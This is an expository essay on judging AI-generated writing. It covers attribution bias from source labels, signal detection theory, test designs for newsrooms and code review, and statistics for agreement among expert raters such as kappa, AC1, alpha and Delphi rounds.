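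Only the AI models had to explain their choices, and their reasons often reversed with the labels. When the labels correctly showed that GPT-4 had written one of the Cockney versions, the models chose it in 9 of 39 judgments, and Mistral Medium 3 called it "standard English with occasional slang". When the labels were swapped, the models chose it in 35 of 39, and Mistral Medium 3 called it "more natural and less forced". In a larger experiment, 14 models judged the same pairs of texts with true and swapped labels, and changed their choice in 32.5% of cases. Arguments about word choice, rules or genre were used to support the other text after the swap about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

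The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may be justifying their choices without giving the actual causes. Nobody knows whether people's reasons would reverse as often, since the people in this experiment gave none. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons for a choice that probably had another cause, so a specific-sounding reason does not prove that the label had no effect.

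People seem harder to sway when they can check a fault. One of the styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When it carried the human label, only 6 of 33 did. These numbers are small, but the human label clearly didn't help. The AI models, however, chose it more often with the human label, in 23 of 36 judgments compared with 11 of 38 with the true one.

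### Telling every rater the same thing

Researchers can give every rater the same belief about who produced all of the work, instead of measuring the effect of that belief. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), ten staff translators at an insurance company checked documents translated from German into English, French or Italian. A machine had translated half of the segments (sentences or paragraphs) and a professional translator the other half, but the researchers told the raters that everything was machine translation. They wanted the raters to judge every segment equally strictly, without wondering who had produced it.

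The translators corrected each segment and flagged three kinds of error. Across the three languages combined, they flagged wrong terminology in 8.4% of the human segments and 11.5% of the machine segments, omissions in 3.0% and 2.8%, and typographical errors in 2.5% and 2.0%. None of these differences was statistically significant within any one language, but with so few errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference in terminology. The translators also edited more of the machine segments than the human ones in English and French, but not in Italian. One rater complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment, but a person had written it.

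Because the raters believed the same thing about every segment, dislike of machine translation cannot easily explain why they edited more of the machine-translated segments than of the human ones. It may still have led them to complain more about both kinds. Testing this would have required another group of raters who believed that every segment was human-translated. Fischer and Läubli suggest such a test but did not run one. They also told the raters not to correct style, so their results can't show whether a translator would have found the machine's sentences too literal.

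Mixing two sources in one document can itself create faults. In the French document, the human translator and the machine used different terms for a sole proprietorship, and a rater flagged the inconsistency. The human's term was wrong according to the company's word list. If both terms had been acceptable, the rater would probably have blamed whichever came second. Random ordering spreads such errors evenly between the sources, but it doesn't remove them. The method therefore suits insurance documents better than novels, where a change of voice every few sentences would ruin the text.

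### Readers who took the better translation for the human one

For novels, researchers can compare long excerpts instead. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 avid readers English translations of the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. For two books, each reader read about 8,000 words of a published translation and the same passage translated by AI agents, without being told which was which.

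Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons. They correctly identified the AI translation in 17, about what guessing would achieve. But in 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the AI translation.

Readers may have liked a version better because they thought a person wrote it, which would be attribution bias. Or they may have liked a version and concluded that a person must have written it, in which case their preference was unbiased. After reading both versions, they said which they preferred before saying which they thought was AI, but they had already guessed each version's source just after reading it.

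*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports the same link for AI-generated art: when people love a work, they think a human made it. One of its studies reanalyses data from 230 people who rated ten poems and, after each rating, said whether they thought a person or an AI had written the poem. Guesses about authorship may still have influenced the ratings, because the consent page said that the study was about authorship and participants may have been guessing as they read.

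In other studies too, participants' guesses about the source can't measure bias on their own, because the quality of the work may have caused the guess. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants gave their lowest ratings to therapists' replies that they had mistaken for ChatGPT's. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the source of advice about as well as chance, but gave higher ratings when they believed that an expert had written it.

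Ferstler and colleagues also collected evidence that depends less on guesses. At least a day later, the readers compared the translations in passages of about 300 words and highlighted good and poor wording. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgments, or 68%. If they had simply favoured the version they took for human, the figure should have been closer to 57%, the share of correct guesses. They marked about 101 words per thousand as poor in the AI translations and 43 in the human ones. They almost always preferred the version with the better balance of highlights, so the highlights give developers a good idea of where the faults were.

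The readers' reasons for calling a text AI were less useful. Some relied on popular beliefs, for example that AI overuses dashes or avoids swearing, and were right only half the time. One reader preferred the human translation but thought it was AI because of its dashes. A maintainer's "Looks AI to me" could be based on similar beliefs.

### Experiments that assign the label

Researchers can avoid the problem with guesses by choosing which label each rater sees. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the real source and the label separately. Advice from a language model scored 4.05 for quality on average, and advice from people scored 3.46. Advice with a human label scored 3.91, and advice with an AI label scored 3.60. The raters were biased against the AI label, but they still scored the model's advice higher than people's, and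 this difference was almost twice as large as the effect of the label.

The effect of a label seems to depend on the kind of work. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), 1,383 people read short factual and fictional pieces by ChatGPT. Whether the label named ChatGPT or "an author" made no meaningful difference to their ratings. In a second experiment, 1,342 people rated ChatGPT's poems slightly lower when they knew the source, mainly when the poem was in the first person. *Know Your Author* (2026) also reports no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction. But in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), average ratings fell when raters were told that ChatGPT had drafted an essay or story. Raters also often disagreed more about the same text, perhaps because only some of them minded that ChatGPT had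 drafted it.

The evidence on clinicians is thin and contradictory. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it deliberately wrong, but some participants believed it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, whereas the other physicians showed no significant difference. The label had no significant effect on how often either group reached the right diagnosis. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians rated it higher when it had the AI label. We can't learn much about AI scribes from either result, because judging whether a note is padded is different from judging diagnostic advice.

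In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with different information about the author. The engineers rated both the code and the author lower when told that the author was junior, but being told that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to either rating. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated authors who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who had not adopted AI accounted for that difference.

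The Microsoft result has limits. Some reviewers may not have noticed the AI label, which was part of a short message about the change. The label also described a human author who had used AI as a tool, and reviewers might react differently to code that an AI agent submitted by itself.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested decisions instead of ratings by asking 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. It found no statistically supported effect of an AI label, but more complex code led people to accept more wrong revisions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used an eye tracker to study 32 practitioners. The practitioners looked at code for longer when it had an AI label, by up to 60% for more complex code, but they did not read it more thoroughly by the researchers'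 measure.

Programmers report a stronger reaction in surveys. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI changes without further explanation than human ones, even after the changes had passed automatic tests. The survey always asked about human changes first, and the question about AI mentioned a human explanation, so the order and the wording may have widened the gap. For now, a team can't assume either that its reviewers are biased or that they are fair, so it has to test them.

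### Sensitivity and threshold

If raters complain more once they believe a text is AI-generated, they may have become worse at telling good passages from bad, or they may tell them apart as well as before but complain more readily. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate these possibilities. It requires passages whose faults the researcher already knows, and the easiest way to get these is to plant a fault in half of a set of clean passages.

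Suppose raters who know nothing about the source flag 60% of passages with a planted fault and 30% of clean ones. Other raters, who believe the same passages are AI-generated, flag 80% and 53%.

The theory assumes that every passage gives the rater some feeling that something is wrong, and that the rater complains when this feeling exceeds a threshold. Faulty passages feel worse on average, but some clean ones feel worse than some faulty ones. If the feelings for each kind of passage follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages is the rater's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime") and measured in standard deviations:

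d′ = z(share of faulty passages flagged) − z(share of clean passages flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. For the raters without a label, d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78. For those who believe AI wrote the passages, d′ = 0.842 − 0.075, or about 0.77. The threshold, measured from the average clean passage, is −z(share of clean passages flagged).

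| What raters believe | Faulty passages flagged | Clean passages flagged | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| AI wrote the passages | 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.08 |

Sensitivity has barely changed, but the threshold has dropped by 0.6. Without a label, raters complain only if a passage feels at least about half a standard deviation worse than the average clean one. When they think a passage is AI-generated, they complain even if it feels slightly better than that average.

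In a hypothetical set of 100 passages, 20 are faulty. Raters who see no label would make 36 complaints, 12 of them about faulty passages. Raters who believe the text is AI-generated would make 58, 16 of them about faulty passages. The second group would find four more faults but raise 18 more false alarms, so a count of complaints alone would wrongly suggest that the writing had become much worse.

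The result would be more worrying if the label had left the first figure at 60% and raised only the second to 53%. Sensitivity would then be 0.18, and the raters' complaints would contain very little information about the text. The radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues seem closer to the case in the table. They rated AI-labelled advice lower by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong, and still distinguished right from wrong. But they gave ratings rather than flagging faults, so the comparison is rough.

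A small test can't measure d′ precisely. With 50 judgments of faulty passages and 50 of clean ones, the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. With 500 of each, the margin shrinks to about 0.16.

### A test for a newsroom

A newspaper could combine several of these methods to find out whether its editors' complaints about AI articles are really about the writing.

1. Collect human and AI articles from the same brief, with similar lengths and the same amount of prior editing. The human-written articles are the controls that the LAMP study lacked.
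2. Plant known faults in half of the articles from each source. Someone could move the result of a council vote to the sixth paragraph, for example, or add a paragraph that repeats an earlier one. An editor who won't take part in the test should check that the other half is reasonably clean.
3. Remove incidental clues to the source. Ferstler and colleagues made the quotation marks in both translations match. After the Microsoft result, it would also be wise to hide the author's name and job title.
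4. Give some editors an article with no label, others the same article with a human label, and others the same article with an AI label. Rotate the labels so that every article appears in all three ways but no editor reads it twice. Khojah and colleagues rotated labels like this, using only human-written code with planted faults.
5. For every complaint, require an error span and a failure type. Ask the editors who they think wrote the article only after they have finished marking it.

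The newspaper can then compare human and AI articles without labels to see whether the writing differs, and compare the same articles with different labels to measure bias. The planted faults show whether a label has changed how well the editors detect faults or only how readily they report them.

Marking an error span makes editors connect each complaint to something in the text, which "This is AI slop" does not do. It also shows whether they found the planted fault. If the fault is a misplaced vote result and the editor highlights a comma, the complaint shouldn't count as finding it. For missing information, the editor can mark where it belongs, as the doctor could have done beside the warfarin dose. A span doesn't rule out bias, however. When the AI models in the Queneau experiment changed their choice with the labels, they often gave specific reasons for both choices.

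False labels also require the newspaper to deceive its staff, and it should explain this to them afterwards. To avoid deception, it can tell readers that some of the texts came from people and some from a computer, without saying which, as Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) did in the main experiment of *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*. This allows a fair comparison of the two kinds of writing, though it can't measure the effect of a label.

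Blinded comparisons can favor either human or AI answers, though some editors may suspect that blinding is a way of making AI look good. In the blinded part of *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated human answers slightly higher than AI answers for reliability and clarity.

### When raters recognise AI writing anyway

Hiding the label achieves little if the style reveals the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, all three evaluators could reliably tell ChatGPT's answers about medicines from physicians' answers, which the researchers call "de facto unblinding". Clinicians in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* also identified the source more often than chance.

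How often readers recognize AI text depends heavily on how it was produced. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians read AI-written descriptions of invented patients. They suspected AI in 77.8% of the descriptions produced from a plain prompt, but in only 14.7% of those produced from the most detailed specification. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared an AI system's diagnostic discussions with those of human experts. They identified the source correctly only 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. They also rated the AI's discussions higher, so they may have assumed, like the readers of the novels, that the better text was human.

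The newspaper can check for this problem by looking at the editors' guesses. If the editors are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right 90% of the time, it failed, and the unlabelled comparison may include bias. The newspaper shouldn't drop the articles whose source the editors guessed correctly, because bad AI articles may be the easiest to recognise, and without them the AI would look better than it is.

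Another option is to edit out the features that reveal AI authorship. This is harmless for quotation marks, but if editors recognise AI articles by their padding, removing it would remove the fault that the test is meant to measure. In that case, swapping the labels is better. An editor who sees a human label on a padded article may have doubts about the author, but probably fewer than with an AI label. If the label doesn't change editors' judgements even of articles they find hard to identify as human or AI, attribution bias is probably not a major problem.

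### Good reasons to care about the source

Knowing who made something can be useful. When a colleague submits code, the reviewer can ask why it works that way, and someone will be responsible for it next year. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about human-written and AI-written code. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI code. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of them when the change was AI-written and for 14.6% when it was human-written.

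These are reasonable concerns about whether to accept a change, but they don't make the code better or worse. A team can have reviewers mark the code without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, then tell them before they decide whether to merge it. The blind marks go into the quality score, and the reviewers can also consider ownership in their decision.

A lower threshold for AI articles can also be sensible, because if they contain more faults than human ones, an editor's vague suspicion about one is more likely to be right. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common faults are and on how serious it is to miss one compared with raising a false alarm. With the figures in the table, and if the relative seriousness of the two errors is the same for AI and human text, the lower threshold would suit a rater who had good reason to think that the odds of a fault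 were about 1.6 times as high in AI text. But the evidence for that belief has to come from blind judgments, because complaints from people who knew the source could themselves reflect a bias against AI.

### Hostile raters and enthusiastic ones

Raters who dislike AI may be the ones who notice the most faults. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologists lowered their ratings much more than the other physicians did when the advice was wrong. They were also the only group that rated advice lower when it had an AI label. Li and colleagues found that raters who were more confident in their own writing were more likely to lower their ratings after learning about AI help. Confidence isn't the same as skill, but a team that excluded everyone who reacted to the label might lose some of its best judges.

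Planting faults in some passages is a fairer way to choose editors. Suppose one editor, who openly hates AI, flags 90% of the faulty passages and 60% of the clean ones, while a more relaxed colleague flags 50% and 30%. The first editor flags far too many clean passages, but is better at telling faulty passages from clean ones, with a d′ of 1.03 against the colleague's 0.52. It makes more sense to keep the hostile editor and correct for the low threshold, for example by asking how serious each fault is and ignoring the mildest complaints.

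Enthusiasm for AI can also distort judgments. Marco and colleagues had MBA students rate film synopses, half of them written by people and half by a small language model. In one version of the experiment, they told readers that AI had written all of the synopses. Compared with the main experiment, ratings of the human-written synopses fell by 6% for readability, but rose by 26% for attractiveness and 21% for creativity. Some readers said they were surprised at how good the texts were. They may have been judging the synopses by what they expected of a machine, a standard that wouldn't matter to a film studio looking for a synopsis.

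The same belief lowered one rating and raised others, so correcting only the overall mark would hide both effects. A team should measure the label's effect separately for each failure type, because its editors might judge AI text too harshly for clumsy grammar and too generously for an ordinary idea.

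## Do experts agree, and what should be done when they do not?

Hiding who wrote a text removes one reason for experts to disagree about it, but others remain. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examined how educated people grade without a common standard. Its 53 readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, and they graded 300 essays by college freshmen. Every essay received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 0 would mean that their grades were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together.

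More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, the researchers found considerable agreement about which essays were better, and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences between readers. Diederich later described the schools by what their members valued most: ideas, correct grammar and spelling, organisation, wording, or a lively style. Profession seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

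Averaging several readers reduces the random part. If r is the typical correlation between two readers, a standard formula by Charles Spearman and William Brown estimates how reliable the average of k readers will be:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.31, it would take nine readers to reach 0.80. But the formula treats any difference between readers as noise. If one reader cares about ideas and another about spelling, their average is a grade neither would defend, and adding readers only makes that grade more stable.

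### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading, because two raters who flag almost everything will almost always agree, even if they never read the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each flagged as many texts as before but picked them at random.

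Suppose two editors check 100 texts for faults. Both flag 90 of them, and each flags five that the other passes. Raw agreement is 90%. Each editor has flagged 95 texts, so by chance they would both flag 90.25% of the texts (0.95 × 0.95) and both pass 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the editors agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

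Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some marks are missing, and it can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the two editors, alpha also comes to about −0.05.

The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one label is very common. His statistic, AC1, has the same form as kappa, but for two labels it sets chance agreement at 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of texts that the raters flag. Chance agreement then can't exceed 0.5, and for the editors it is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

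The table compares the two editors with a pair who also agree on 90 texts but flag only half of them, and with a pair who each flag 95 texts at random.

| | Both flag 90, split on 10 | Both flag 45, both pass 45, split on 10 | Each flags 95 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

AC1 is a good guide to how often two raters will give the same answer, but kappa is a better guide to whether they can tell faulty texts from clean ones. The raters in the first column show no sign that they can, because they never agreed that a text was clean. Statisticians call this column the kappa paradox, and many conclude that AC1 is the better measure. I think the last column shows that the choice isn't so simple, because two editors who never opened the texts would get an AC1 of 0.90. A team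 should publish the counts themselves, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether treatments were assigned to individuals or to whole communities. They agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly all the trials assigned treatments to individuals. AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues recommend using it in every case. But the evaluators also classified the trials' designs, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues report that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, and anyone relying on AC1 alone would have missed this weakness.

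Alpha has the same problem as kappa. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far AI models had recognised a user's delusions on each day of a long conversation. Alpha was slightly negative for the four models the raters agreed about most. These models never got past the first stage of recognition, so their scores barely varied.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. Applying the scale to AC1 tends to make agreement look better than it is. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians scored 0.57 on kappa and 0.76 on AC1 for the same set of diagnoses, so their agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods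 for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1.

### Do copy-editors agree about slop?

Shaib and colleagues used several of these statistics in their study of AI "slop". They began with written definitions from their 19 experts, 11 of whom had come across the term before. Nine experts mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, and six poor coherence. The researchers turned these definitions into a codebook, and five professional copy-editors tried it on ten news articles and ten short answers to search questions. After the editors discussed their disagreements, the researchers settled on seven codes.

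Three of the editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then marked the main collection. All three read the same 10 answers and 45 articles, which included both human-written and AI versions. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each passage one or more codes.

The editors agreed fairly well on where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the text one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's highlights. This measure can overstate agreement when one editor highlights a lot, and the third editor made 12.6 highlights per article, compared with 5.9 and 3.7 for the others. Still, the writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs also agreed more about where the faults were than about what to call them.

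The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks worse when a label is uncommon, but the editors called 36% of the articles slop, and AC1 was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. Agreement was somewhat better on the news articles alone, where one pair reached a kappa of 0.29.

The table shows how far the three editors agreed on whether each fault appeared somewhere in a text.

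| Code | What the editors marked | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Wrong, invented or misleading information | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | One-sidedness, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Density | Many words with little information | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation, or text that is hard to follow | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | Failure to address the question or purpose | 0.24 | 0.17 |
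| Tone | Unnatural, wordy, overcomplicated or unsuitable language | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Shaib and colleagues consider the first four codes dependable because their AC1 is above 0.5. But the kappas are low for every code, and the detailed figures for density suggest why. The first two editors had an AC1 of 0.94 for density. The published statistics imply that one text was flagged by both of them, three by only one of them, and 51 by neither. The third editor flagged at least 23. The first two therefore agreed mainly that density was rarely a problem, while the third found it in almost half of the texts. I would not yet use the code to decide whether a particular article is padded.

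The editors also seemed to weigh faults differently. Across the whole collection, they were more likely to label a text "slop" if it had more highlights, and all seven codes helped to predict that label. But when each editor was considered separately, density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted the first editor's verdicts, only density predicted the second's, and no code reliably predicted the third's. In their meetings, the editors attributed their remaining differences to editing style, which sounds much like Diederich's schools of thought.

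The faults that best predicted the label also depended on the purpose of the text. In the short answers, factual and structural faults were the best predictors, while style and relevance mattered more in the news articles. A single "slop score" for both kinds of text would have to mix two standards.

Disagreement like this also limits what comparing an AI system with the editors can show. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 which texts were slop, its kappa with the human labels was 0.01. GPT-5 may well be a poor judge of slop, but no judge could have agreed closely with all three editors.

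### Physicians and yes-or-no criteria

Physicians disagree even when they only have to decide whether an answer contains a particular piece of advice. HealthBench, which marks AI answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, includes a large set of such decisions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of them, made by 186 physicians. In 29,511 cases, at least two physicians had judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of these. Overall, physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two physicians who ticked "met" at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

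Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, and which physician was marking accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% includes disagreement between physicians, but also differences in quality between answers that both physicians noticed, because the calculation had no separate term for the answer.

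Their mostly unsuccessful attempts to predict which cases physicians would disagree on are more informative. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The most useful clue came from labels that other physicians had given some of the conversations. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or written ambiguously. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians agree that a good answer to an unsettled medical question should say that it is unsettled. But if the patient's age or medication is missing, each physician has to imagine it, and they may imagine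 different patients. These labels explained only 3.4% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but nobody can say how much because no physician judged the same case twice.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compared two groups of physicians on a Chinese benchmark. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents, who are still in training. The second had 45 more senior physicians. Each group judged answers by 11 AI models to 250 cases, with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, which makes 82,500 decisions. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1. For the decision "met", they calculated:

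F1 = 2 × decisions both groups marked "met" ÷ (2 × decisions both marked "met" + decisions on which they differed)

They did the same for "not met" and averaged the two results. Because both groups accepted slightly more than half of the criteria, coin tosses would score about 0.5. The groups' agreement ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2.

One case shows what the physicians disagreed about. A patient with long-standing diabetes reports chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a sensible overview and recognised the warning signs, but agreement on its answer was only 0.25, compared with 0.92 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer. Many of the disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care or not to change medicines without a doctor. Claude's answer left several of these implicit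 or gave only general advice, and the physicians differed on whether that was enough.

The wording of such criteria is at least partly to blame, though senior physicians may also expect different things from residents. The result suggests that agreement measured once may not hold. Raters may apply a criterion consistently to one model's answers but disagree about another's because the second model writes less explicitly.

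### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Better wording doesn't always help experts agree. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each reply. They scored eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness, from 1 to 5, using detailed descriptions of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences.

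The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the marks that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Disagreement was greater for replies about suicide, where mistakes are most dangerous, than for those about attention deficit disorder.

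The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply explained the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that to earn a high mark, a reply had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

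Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that an average of those views would represent none of them. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is. I also think part of the dispute about boundaries could be settled by using the criterion "The reply says that it is an AI", because all three would probably give the same answer for almost every reply. They would still disagree about whether a good reply has to say so, but everyone could see that this was the disagreement.

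### Finding the cause

The right response depends on why the experts disagree. The table lists three common causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | Raters see the same thing in the output but differ on whether it counts | Calibration meetings and narrower definitions |
| Missing context | Raters imagine different readers, patients or requests | The original request and background, or a "can't tell" option |
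| Different standards | Raters agree on the facts and the definition but not on what matters | Delphi rounds, one deciding expert, or separate scores |

A team can test for these in turn. Suppose two editors disagree about whether each of 40 articles is padded. A month later, they mark the articles again without seeing their old marks and agree on 8, so those disagreements were probably due to inconsistency. After the team shows them the brief for each remaining article, they agree on another 12, mostly background pieces for readers new to town. A new definition, under which a one-sentence reminder of earlier events is not padding, settles 11 more. In the last 9, both editors can point to the same repeated explanation but disagree about whether readers need it, so rewriting the definition again won't help.

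### Calibration meetings and Delphi rounds

In a calibration meeting, raters first mark the same sample separately, then compare their marks and clarify the codebook. Most of the disagreements at the copy-editors' first meeting were about terms and procedure, which a discussion can settle quickly. For example, they disagreed about whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar, and whether to mark every fault or only the worst ones. But even after three rounds, their agreement on which codes a text deserved was only about 0.4 on a version of alpha that gives credit for partial overlap.

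Giving raters fewer options can also help. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), which tested ways for experts to rate AI answers to clinical questions, a "partially agree" option made the ratings more variable without adding anything useful. But fewer options also leave raters fewer ways to disagree, so a team shouldn't take higher agreement as proof that they are judging better. The team should also measure agreement on new texts, with the raters working alone, because agreement reached in a meeting may only show that everyone deferred to the most senior person.

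The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is meant to prevent that. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. This repeats for several rounds, until the answers stop changing much. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their estimates differed by a factor of 100 at first and by a factor of about two at the end.

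Nobody could check whether the final estimates were right, and some of the experts may have just moved toward the group. Delphi rounds are also too slow for marking individual outputs, but they suit decisions that a team makes once, such as how serious each failure type is. For example, a hospital could ask 12 clinicians to rate the seriousness of an unexplained change in dose. A junior doctor who had seen such a change harm a patient could explain a high rating without having to contradict a department head. If the ratings still fall into two groups after three rounds, the hospital has learned that its clinicians hold different standards, and it should not use a fourth round to force agreement.

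### Weighting experts by their record

Experts may also disagree because some are better judges than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for giving the better judges more influence. Each expert first answers perhaps ten questions to which the organiser already knows the answers. The answers are numbers, such as a failure rate, and for each one the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The organiser then scores each expert on calibration and information. Calibration is how well the true answers fit the expert's estimates, so an expert whose ranges miss six answers out of ten scores badly. Information is how narrow the ranges are, because a very wide range usually contains the true answer but is of little use.

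weight = calibration × information

An expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. The organiser uses the weights to combine the experts' estimates for the questions that matter, whose answers nobody knows yet. Risk analysts have used the method to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Weighting experts by their accuracy is hard to apply to craft because questions such as "Is this article padded?" have no answer key. A team could treat the majority's verdict as correct, but it would then give the most weight to whoever agrees with the majority. An editor who noticed a fault that everyone else had missed would lose influence for it. If most of the panel prioritised ideas, readers who cared about organisation would look incompetent.

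Some related questions do have answers. A team can plant faults in clean texts, as in the newsroom test, and see which editors find them. It can also ask for numerical predictions, which fit Cooke's method better, and then measure the results. For example, it could ask how many of 50 readers will be able to say how the council voted, or how many minutes another programmer will need to change the discount in the code. But an editor who is good at predicting what readers remember may be no better than others at judging tone, so the weights should apply only to judgments close to the test questions. A team also cannot use a test of accuracy to decide whether a chatbot ought to remind every user that it is an AI.

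### One expert or a panel?

Husain and Shankar recommend handling disagreement by appointing one expert as a "benevolent dictator". *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that engineers and product managers first review outputs together, since engineers notice technical faults and product managers notice unmet needs. Later, one person who understands the users should take over and judge results, such as whether the system has made an appointment, without having to examine how the software did it.

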